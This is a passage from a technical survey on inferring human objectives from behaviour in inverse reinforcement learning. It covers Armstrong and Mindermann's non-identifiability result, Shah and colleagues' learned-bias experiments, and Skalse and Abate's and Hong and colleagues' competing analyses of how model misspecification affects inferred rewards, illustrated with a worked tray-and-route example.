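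Markkula and Dogar don't object to machine-learned models that capture the aspects of human behaviour that matter, but they are concerned that training doesn't reveal which aspects those are. A forecasting network can have a low average error even if its few mistakes occur in exactly the encounters where a collision is possible.

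## Whether behaviour alone can reveal both a person's objective and their rationality

A cloned model predicts what people do without showing what they want, while the other models need the designer to supply a rule for how people choose. Ideally, a robot would learn both the rule and the objective from behaviour. Some robots in earlier sections did so by inferring $\beta$ or a false belief along with $w$, but each had only a short list of human models to choose from. In 2017, Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a robot could infer without such a list.

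"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) treats a human model as a function $p$, called a planner, that maps a person's reward function $R$ to their policy $\pi$, so that $p(R)=\pi$. The robot has to work out both $p$ and $R$ from $\pi$. The paper assumes that the robot already knows $\pi$ completely, including what the person would do in situations that haven't come up, so any failure to identify $p$ and $R$ can't be due to a shortage of data.

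Any function from rewards to policies counts as a planner, including one that returns the person's policy $\pi$ for every reward. With that planner, every reward function fits the person's behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any objective.

In the tray example, someone who always takes the long route may have $w=4$ and pick the route with the highest reward. They may instead have $w=1$ and pick the route with the lowest, since the long route then scores −6 and the short one −5. If they take the long route purely from habit, $w$ could be anything.

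The Boltzmann model avoids this problem only because designers don't let $\beta$ be negative. With $\beta=-2$, a person with $w=1$ would take the long route on 88% of trips, exactly as often as a person with $w=4$ and $\beta=1$. Ruling out negative values is an assumption about people, even if it seems obvious, and the robot didn't learn it by watching them.

### Why more observation doesn't help

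If people are fully rational, a robot can narrow down their objective by watching them in varied environments. Varying the environment also helps tell apart the two people above. If the dry route took 9 seconds, the person who maximises reward with $w=4$ would switch to the short route, while the person who minimises it with $w=1$ would stay on the long one.

But no environment can distinguish the first person from their exact opposite, who gains 1 for every second spent and a further 4 for crossing the patch, and always picks the route they like least. Reversing both the preferences and the way of choosing leaves the choice unchanged, so these two people take the same route in every building. A planner can also follow a different rule in each building, so even $w=1$ fits whatever the person does if the planner is strange enough.

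The robot can't protect itself by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that whatever policy the robot follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. The reason is that if $R$ is a candidate, so is $-R$. Let $V_R(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under $R$. For any robot policy $\pi_r$, the regrets under the two candidates add up to the whole gap between the best and worst policies:

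$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi_r,R)+\mathrm{Reg}(\pi_r,-R)=\max_\pi V_R(\pi)-\min_\pi V_R(\pi)$$

At least one of the two regrets must therefore be at least half the gap. Suppose the robot carries the tray for the person, and the candidates are the reward function for $w=4$ and its negative. The rewards of the two routes differ by 2, so the long route has a regret of 0 under the first candidate and 2 under the second. Choosing a route by coin toss gives an average regret of 1 under both, and no other policy has a lower worst-case regret.

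### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a robot applying this rule to pairs of planner and objective would not reject a planner that reverses someone's every wish, even though such a planner seems needlessly complicated. They measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. They give three very simple pairs, which they call degenerate, that fit any behaviour.

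| Planner | Objective | The person in the tray example | What a robot serving this objective would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the same policy whatever the objective | 0 for everything | Takes the long route but cares about nothing | Anything at all |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person would do, 0 for anything else | Wants to take the long route for its own sake | Copy the person, including their mistakes |
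| Greedy in reverse: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person would do, 0 for anything else | Hates the long route and takes it for that reason | Anything except what the person would do |

The degenerate pairs in the table are at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. The shortest program for any pair that fits can be extended with a few lines that apply the planner to the objective, which gives the policy, and a few more that turn the policy into one of the degenerate pairs. Negating both parts of a pair also takes very little code, so a sensible account of someone's objective is about as simple as the opposite account.

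Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible account is considerably more complex than the degenerate pairs. One reason is that a sensible account has to quantify each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account must also settle questions on which people disagree. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in a study of risky choices sometimes changed their minds about which answer was rational.

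This is the weakest part of the argument, because a complicated account can still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If people pursue an objective in a biased way, the shortest program for their policy might contain both the objective and the biases. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because each would be that same program plus a few lines.

The best answer is that a sensible account also determines how far each action falls short of the best one. The degenerate pairs contain almost no such information, because the shortfall is the same at every step. Nobody has found a simple way to calculate people's mistakes from their policy, and unless one exists, a sensible account needs a longer program than the degenerate pairs do. Even if it doesn't, simplicity still can't distinguish the right account from its opposite.

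In physics, a "law" could similarly fit every observation by listing everything that ever happens. But physicists can test rival laws by running new experiments. The robot already knows what the person would do in every situation, so no further experiment on their behaviour could distinguish between the remaining pairs of objective and rationality. Yet those pairs can require the robot to do opposite things.

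### Testing the premises

The simplicity results depend on the programming language. If a language had a one-character name for the right pair of objective and rationality, that pair would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the steps used to build the degenerate pairs, such as negating a function or searching for a maximum, need only short programs. They acknowledge that how short is a matter of intuition. A designer could choose a language suited to describing people, with short commands for hunger or forgetting, but that would build assumptions about people into the language.

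Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, because that planner runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the objective to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs in the table, but still allows a person who is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

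Another premise is that the robot has no information except the person's behaviour. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a policy covers everything a person does, including what they say. If someone says they would have avoided the wet patch had they seen it, the robot can treat this as evidence about $w$ only if it assumes people usually mean what they say.

Information about how a person reached a decision could help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. Her cards suggest that she will win, but Bob's confidence suggests that he will. She stays in, either because she wants the money and trusts her cards, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and trusts his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could find out which by checking whether she calculated her chances from her cards or from Bob's manner.

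That check depends on the program's variables meaning what their names suggest, but a brain has no variable names. Steven Byrnes raised the same difficulty in a forum exchange with Armstrong. He guessed Armstrong's view was that even a perfect model of the brain wouldn't help without a function that extracts beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

### The assumptions people share

People infer one another's preferences every day, and they often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation and that go beyond a preference for simple explanations. These "normative assumptions" include beliefs about which objectives are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

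This is compatible with the evidence that people disagree about rationality if they share some basic assumptions, such as that others mostly pursue what they want, and disagree about the details. But shared assumptions can still be false. The people who rated explanations for the walker's trip to the donut shop may have agreed on a wrong explanation.

Normative assumptions also determine whether a robot has helped someone or manipulated them. Suppose a robot shows a person an advertisement and they buy the product. They may be rational and now want it, or their objective may be unchanged and the advertisement has made them act against it. Both explanations fit the purchase, but only the second gives the robot a reason to stop showing the advertisement.

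Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak assumptions about the planner and the objective would let a robot infer the rest from data.

### Learning an unknown bias from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) used simulated people to test whether a robot could learn human biases instead of assuming them. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A robot that treats the delay as random noise can't tell whether the student wanted to finish sooner or later than they did. If it assumes the wrong bias, such as overvaluing immediate rewards, it may conclude that the student enjoys working late at night.

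One method represents the planner as a neural network that takes a map and its rewards and returns a policy. The network's structure imitates the repeated Bellman updates of an ordinary planning program. Training can adjust the network to make its policies match the person's when the rewards are known, or adjust the rewards when the network is fixed.

Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This doesn't rule out a person who minimises the opposite reward, so they add a further assumption, which differs between the two versions of the method:

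- In the first version, the robot knows the person's objective in some tasks. It trains the network on those tasks, then fixes it and infers the rewards in the others.
- In the second version, the person is close to optimal. The robot trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents and uses it to make a first estimate of the rewards. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

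The simulated people moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. One person planned optimally, one was short-sighted, and two discounted future rewards hyperbolically, one naively and the other with foresight. One overestimated how reliably their moves would succeed, and another underestimated it. Six more people planned in the same six ways, but with Boltzmann noise added. Each version of the method received 8,000 demonstrations, and the first version knew the objective for 7,000 of them.

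The score is the reward a robot would earn by planning optimally for the inferred objective, as a percentage of the maximum. The table gives averages over the six people in each group.

| Method | People without noise | People with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choice | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learned planner, some objectives known | 87 | 92 | 90 |
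| Learned planner, starting near optimal | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Learned planner, no near-optimal start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal choice | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the planner gave better results on average than assuming a fixed one, but it beat the Boltzmann assumption by only 6 to 10 percentage points. When people's choices had no noise, learning did no better than assuming optimal choice. An exact planning program did better than either, even though it ignored the biases, because the network only approximates good planning. Shah and colleagues conclude that this approximation hurts performance more than learning the biases helps. That holds for choices without noise, but when choices were noisy, the exact planner did far worse than the learned ones because its assumption was badly wrong.

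The task was also forgiving, because a robot could score well just by finding the most rewarding square and staying there. A robot that assumes the person acts optimally can identify that square as long as the person eventually reaches it.

The version with no near-optimal start shows why the theorem matters in practice. For the optimal person, it predicted 72% of moves in new grids, more than any other method, but its inferred rewards were almost useless to a robot. The exact planner predicted 26% of the same person's moves but earned 98% of the maximum reward. High accuracy is difficult because several moves are often equally good. A designer who chose the method that best predicted behaviour would have picked one that got the objective wrong.

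All these people were simulated, and each had the same bias in every task. Real people probably have different biases in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, so what a robot learns about someone's planning in one task may not apply to another.

### What later work assumes instead

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that either better psychology or learning from data will ever produce an error-free model of humans. Later work still has to assume something about rationality, and that assumption affects what a robot can learn.

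Economists usually assume that people are rational. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with a branch of economics that infers preferences from sequences of choices. The models in this branch use random utility, so they treat people as optimal. To choose among the objectives that still fit, researchers fix the reward of one action. For example, a study of serialised fiction by Lee and colleagues sets the reward for giving up on a story to zero. This reduces the ambiguity about the objective but doesn't test the assumption that people are rational. A reader who keeps buying episodes out of compulsion would appear to value them.

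The assumption can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. They believe it is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning.

Behaviour tends to reveal less under weaker assumptions, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved for no-regret learners. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem of identifying an objective to an agent's whole model of the world, including its beliefs about how events are related. It examines which actions the agent might take in a new situation, given all the models that remain possible, without trying to identify the right one.

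A robot can also try to change how well a person chooses while their objective stays the same. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot collects some demonstrations, then asks for more and tells the person which neglected features to pay attention to. It assumes a high rationality coefficient for those features in the second set and a low one for the rest, with the same objective throughout.

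In the tray example, the robot could tell the person about the wet patch. Suppose they have taken the short route five times, and the robot initially gave them a 50% chance of having seen the patch. The probability that $w=4$ is then 0.42. If they take the long route after the warning, that probability rises to 0.70, and the probability that they hadn't known about the patch rises from 0.84 to 0.92. These figures assume that the warning changes only what the person knows. If they take the long route because they think the robot wants them to, the robot will wrongly infer that they mind the wet floor.

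## How inaccurate a model can be before the inferred objective is wrong

Any model of human behaviour that a designer assumes will be at least slightly wrong. In their long paper of November 2024, Skalse and Abate write that this misspecification may be manageable if small errors in the model lead only to small errors in the inferred objective, but "practically insurmountable" if a slight error can produce a badly wrong objective.

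### Two standards for a good enough objective

In 2023, Skalse and Abate put the question in a precise form. Let $f$ be the human model the robot assumes and $g$ the way the person really acts. Each maps an objective to a policy. If the person's objective is $\theta^*$, the robot observes the policy $g(\theta^*)$. With unlimited data, it settles on an objective $\hat\theta$ that explains this policy under its own model:

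$$f(\hat\theta)=g(\theta^*)$$

The model $f$ is robust to $g$ if every $\hat\theta$ that satisfies this equation is close enough to $\theta^*$, whatever $\theta^*$ is. The definition also requires that the robot would succeed if its model were right, and that $f$ can produce any behaviour the person shows, since otherwise no objective would fit.

Suppose the robot in the tray example assumes $\beta=1$ and considers every value of $w$, while the person's true values are $w=4$ and $\beta=0.5$. The person takes the long route on 73% of trips. Under the robot's model, someone with $w=3$ would take it equally often, so the robot infers $w=3$.

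Skalse and Abate use two standards to decide whether such an error matters. Under the lenient standard, the inferred objective only has to have the same optimal policies as the real one. The robot meets this standard here because the long route is best for both values of $w$. Under the strict standard, the two objectives must rank all policies in the same order, including the bad ones.

The strict standard matters when the robot can't carry out the best policy. Suppose a person has three routes. The second is worse than the first by 1, and the third is worse by 3. The person chooses at random on 60% of trips because they aren't paying attention, and otherwise takes the best route. They therefore use the best route 60% of the time and each of the others 20%. A robot that assumes $\beta=1$ infers that the other two are equally bad, each 1.1 worse than the first. The robot has identified the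 best route, but if that route is too narrow for it, it has no reason to prefer the second to the third.

Both standards apply only to the task the robot watched. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models can guarantee the right optimal policies once the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, even if the model of the person is correct.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

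| Model the robot assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | None | None, and the ranking may be wrong even without an error |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, as long as the person's most probable actions are the optimal ones | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they are hard to describe simply | Only a wrong $\beta$ |

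The result for full rationality holds because two objectives lead to the same optimal actions exactly when they have the same optimal policies. If a person acts suboptimally, any objective that makes their behaviour look optimal must therefore have different optimal policies from their real one. For example, someone with $w=4$ who always takes the short route will lead the robot to infer that $w$ is at most 2. The result shows only that, for any departure from the model, there is at least one objective that the robot would get wrong.

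A Boltzmann robot searches for an objective under which its formula reproduces the person's choice probabilities. Because the formula gives the highest probability to the best action, the robot infers that whatever the person does most often in each situation is best. If the person's most frequent action really is the best one in each situation, the robot gets the optimal policies right. The other probabilities can be almost anything above zero, which is why the robot met the lenient standard in the example of the inattentive person with three routes.

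This tolerance covers many kinds of noise but few strong biases. Someone who hasn't seen the wet patch takes the short route on 88% of trips even if $w=4$, so their most common choice is the wrong one and the robot's inference fails.

For the strict standard, Skalse and Abate first work out which changes to an objective preserve the ranking of all policies. The three are potential shaping, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average reward. For example, if a lift is equally likely to be fast or slow, adding 3 to the reward for a fast ride and subtracting 3 from the reward for a slow one changes no policy's expected reward.

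They then prove that an inaccurate model still leads to the right objective only if the person acts as the model predicts for an equivalent objective. Three kinds of change to the rewards keep the objective equivalent. Two of them, potential shaping and moving reward between outcomes, don't affect Boltzmann-rational behaviour. The third, multiplying the rewards by a positive constant, has the same effect as changing $\beta$, so the model can have the wrong $\beta$ and the inferred objective will still be right. The same argument applies to maximum causal entropy. However, the person's $\beta$ has to be constant across situations. If someone is careful at one junction and careless at another, the robot will infer that the first choice matters more to them. It will still identify the best action at each junction but may rank the other policies wrongly.

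Maximum causal entropy does less well under the lenient standard because a person who follows it may usually take a worse action. In the earlier example with three paths, paths 1 and 2 share their first stretch. If path 3 is better than both by 0.3 and $\beta=1$, the person takes it only 40% of the time, because the model adds a bonus for the later choice between the other two. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that paths 1 and 2 were better. Conversely, if path 3 is worse by 0.3, a Boltzmann-rational person takes it 43% of the time, and a robot that assumes maximum causal entropy concludes that it is the best path.

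### A wrong discount factor

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain why with a task in which someone can reach a place directly or through another place. Suppose, for example, that a person leaving their desk can go straight home or stop at the kitchen first. The person uses a discount factor of 0.9, but the robot assumes 0.8.

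| | Person's real objective | Another objective that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for going to the kitchen | 1 | 17 |
| Reward for then going home | 0 | −20 |
| Reward for going straight home | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the kitchen route at a discount factor of 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Value of the kitchen route at a discount factor of 0.9 | 1 | −1 |

With $\beta=1$, the person stops at the kitchen 73% of the time. At the robot's discount factor, both objectives predict exactly this rate, so the robot cannot distinguish them however much data it has. As in the desk-and-sofa example, they differ by potential shaping, which is guaranteed to preserve the best choice only at the discount factor it was designed for. At the person's own discount factor, the second objective makes going straight home the better choice.

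If the robot picked the second objective and kept planning with a discount factor of 0.8 in the same building, it would still stop at the kitchen, because its two errors would cancel out. The wrong objective causes harm when someone later corrects the discount factor, uses the objective in another task, or treats it as a description of what the person likes.

In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct optimal policies. Their 2024 paper proves that there is no such guarantee. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.81 but the model assumes 0.8, and the objective gives 161 for going to the kitchen and −200 for then going home. The trip is worth 1 at 0.8 and −1 at 0.81, so the error changes whether the trip is worth making. A smaller error can have the same effect if the rewards are larger.

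This also suggests limiting the size of rewards as a partial remedy. If the designer allowed only rewards between -20 and 20, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor could change the value of the kitchen route by at most 0.2, too little to reverse an advantage of 1. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate objectives could avoid some of their negative results. For instance, if the person cares about only a single transition, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best. But they warn that the restricted set must still contain the person's real objective. The right discount factor is also hard to find, because published estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely.

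### Wrong transition probabilities

The same problem arises when the robot is wrong about what actions do. Skalse and Abate describe a person on a grid with a slippery floor, where trying to step right is equally likely to move the person right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one objective gives 1 for each of these movements, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 on the slippery floor, so they lead to the same prediction of how often the person will try to step right. On a floor with good grip, the person always moves straight, so stepping right earns 1 under the first objective and −1 under the second.

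Few people care whether they moved straight or diagonally, and a designer could exclude objectives that depend on this by letting the reward depend only on the state and the chosen action, but that would not remove the whole problem. Potential shaping adds a term that averages over the states an action can lead to, so shaping that has no effect on the best policy under one set of transition probabilities can change it under another.

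### Measuring the distance between objectives

To say that an error is large or small, Skalse and Abate need a distance between objectives. Subtracting one set of rewards from the other doesn't work well, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing what the person should do. They use a STARC metric (short for "standardised reward comparison"), which removes such differences first. Let $c(R)$ be the smallest reward function that differs from $R$ only by potential shaping and by moving reward between outcomes, where the size $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared rewards. The distance is

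$$d(R_1,R_2)=\frac12\left\lVert\frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert}-\frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert}\right\rVert$$

The division is skipped if $c(R)$ is zero. The distance is 0 if the two objectives rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. An objective that is indifferent between all policies is 0.5 away from any other. The paper also gives 0.5 for two unrelated (orthogonal) objectives, but the formula gives 0.71.

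For the inattentive person with three routes, the distance between the real and inferred objectives is 0.35. In the tray example, with only two routes, the distance is 0 if two objectives favour the same route and 1 if they favour different ones. This can be very different from the squared difference in $w$:

| Real $w$ | Inferred $w$ | Squared difference | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 1,296 | 0 |
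| 2.01 | 1.99 | 0.0004 | 1 |

The main argument for STARC is that it bounds worst-case regret from above and below. Suppose a robot replaces one policy with another that its inferred objective rates at least as highly. The most the person can lose, as a share of the gap between their best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the STARC distance. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret.

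Using this measure, Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, a robot cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. The result covers all three standard models. A wrong $\beta$ still does no harm, because the distance does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

They also prove that no model whose probabilities change smoothly with the objective, which includes both noisy models, is robust to small errors in those probabilities. In the second row of the table, someone with $w=2.01$ takes the long route on 50.25% of trips at $\beta=1$, and someone with $w=1.99$ takes it on 49.75%. An error of half a percentage point in the model can therefore reverse the ranking and produce the largest possible distance.

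In this case, the wrong route costs the person only a hundredth of a second. It still counts as a complete failure under STARC, which measures the loss against the gap between best and worst, also a hundredth of a second. Skalse and Abate concede that objectives with rewards close to zero are not very worrying in themselves. But they show that fixing the overall size of the rewards doesn't exclude such cases. For example, a person might care a great deal about reaching the other side of the room and hardly at all about which route they take.

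### When a better model guarantees a better inference

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion. They measure error in the objective by the squared distance between the real and inferred reward parameters. They measure error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to the probability the model gives it, averaged over the actions the person takes.

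"On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models" first shows how to construct, for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose objective the robot gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. If $\theta$ is near 0 they prefer low numbers, and if it is near 1 they prefer high ones. The robot sees them pick 1 and infers that $\theta$ is near 1. In fact $\theta$ is near 0, but the person greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, they hardly ever pick a number inside it, so their overall behaviour is almost the same as the robot's model predicts.

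Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to affect exactly the actions that were recorded. The construction also requires the robot to have recorded an action the person almost never takes.

To exclude such cases, they assume that the person's real choice rule and the robot's model are both strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against $\theta$, the curve bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. The curve then has at most one peak, and a small change in the probabilities can't move the best-fitting $\theta$ far. Under this assumption, they prove that

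$$\mathbb E\big[\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\ \le\ \frac2c\,\mathbb E_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s,\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s,\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the person's real policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the robot's model of it, and the right-hand average is over the situations the person encounters. The bound is linear in the squared error, so a model with a quarter of the divergence halves the limit on the error itself.

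How useful the bound is depends on $c$. The person from the start of this section has $w=4$ and $\beta=0.5$, but the robot believes that $\beta=1$, which gives a divergence of 0.083. If $w$ must be between 1 and 4, $c$ is 0.049 and the bound on the squared error is 3.4. The actual squared error is 1, since the robot infers $w=3$. If $w$ could range from 1 to 10, $c$ would fall to 0.0003, because people who mind the patch a lot all behave nearly alike. The bound would then be about 490, although the squared error could never exceed 81.

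Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that results from a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Both bounds shrink in proportion to the error, but the constants can be very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500, which rules out almost nothing.

Their assumption can also fail in simple tasks. In their example, a three-by-three grid, going up is best when $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not from 4 to 6. The probability of going up then has two peaks as $\theta$ varies, and a small error in the model could make the robot's estimate of $\theta$ jump from one peak to the other.

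### Experiments with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues tested whether the error in the objective stays small in practice. In three small gridworlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer place worth 1. There was lava in the way, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others discounted the future too heavily. The robot assumed a noisily rational person with correct beliefs and inferred the value of the goal. Small differences between the person and the model led to small errors in the inferred value.

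They found the same in a version of Lunar Lander in which the robot had to infer where the landing pad was. The simulated players either misjudged the power of the engines or were still learning to fly.

For a test with real behaviour, Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, including members of their own laboratory. Players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers cloned a single policy from all 10 players' games and used it as the true human policy. They then gave the robot a series of models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The more of the human policy a model contained, the more accurately the robot inferred the position of the landing pad.

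This is encouraging but limited evidence. At the end of the series, the robot's model is identical to the policy it is trying to explain, so some improvement is almost inevitable. Real models don't usually improve by moving in a straight line towards the truth. A designer who adds risk aversion to a model but leaves out a person's false belief may make its predictions better in some situations and worse in others. Pooling the players also hides differences between them. In every experiment, the robot inferred only one number from a limited range. In the gridworlds, it considered only values from 1 to 4, so it could never be wrong by more than 2.

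### Where the two sides disagree

Skalse and Abate agree with Hong and colleagues that a tiny error in the model can in theory ruin the inference, but the two groups disagree about whether the conditions that prevent this are reasonable. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues' analysis measures distance badly, assumes that only one objective fits the data best, and doesn't establish whether strong log-concavity normally holds.

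The second and third objections are closely related. If two different objectives produced identical behaviour, strong log-concavity would require the objective halfway between them to give every action a higher probability than they do. This is impossible because the probabilities must sum to 1. The assumption therefore excludes any pair of objectives that produce the same behaviour, such as the two in the kitchen example. Skalse and Abate's results about discount factors and transition probabilities depend on such pairs.

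The kitchen example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose the designer knows that going home from the kitchen is worth 2 and that going straight home is worth 0, so the robot only has to infer the reward for going to the kitchen. Using a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9 makes it overestimate that reward by 0.2, and halving the error in the discount factor would halve the overestimate. Hong and colleagues describe this kind of steady improvement. If the robot has to infer all three rewards, the error in the inferred rewards can be arbitrarily large.

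Their choice of distance is easier to defend than the objection suggests. Hong and colleagues chose it because the robot may later use the objective in an unspecified task, where even a small disagreement could be harmful. For example, the objectives for $w=4$ and $w=40$ have a STARC distance of zero, but they lead to different routes if the dry route becomes much longer. However, the squared difference depends on the units of the reward and can miss a reversed preference. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that more robust measures exist.

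Skalse and Abate's theorems concern the worst case, so one misleading pair of objectives is enough to show that a model isn't robust, even if the robot would infer nearly every other objective correctly. The theorems don't show how often a robot with a sensible prior would pick the wrong objective from that pair. Skalse and Abate suggest studying whether the error is small with high probability, given a distribution over objectives.

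Earlier simulations suggest that the average case differs from the worst case. In Freedman and colleagues' tests, wrong choice sets usually did little harm. Chan and colleagues found that a roughly correct model of a bias often prevented most of the damage, although their robot had few objectives to choose from.

The risk is therefore likely to be lowest when the robot infers a few weights on known features and people with different weights behave noticeably differently. It is higher when the reward function is a neural network that can represent almost anything, because the robot can then infer the misleading objectives. Skalse and Abate recommend inspecting learned objectives carefully and combining behaviour with other sources of information. A simple check would be to recompute the best policy under several plausible discount factors. In the kitchen example, the best policy under the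 misleading objective goes to the kitchen at 0.8 and straight home at 0.9, so the designer would know not to rely on that objective.
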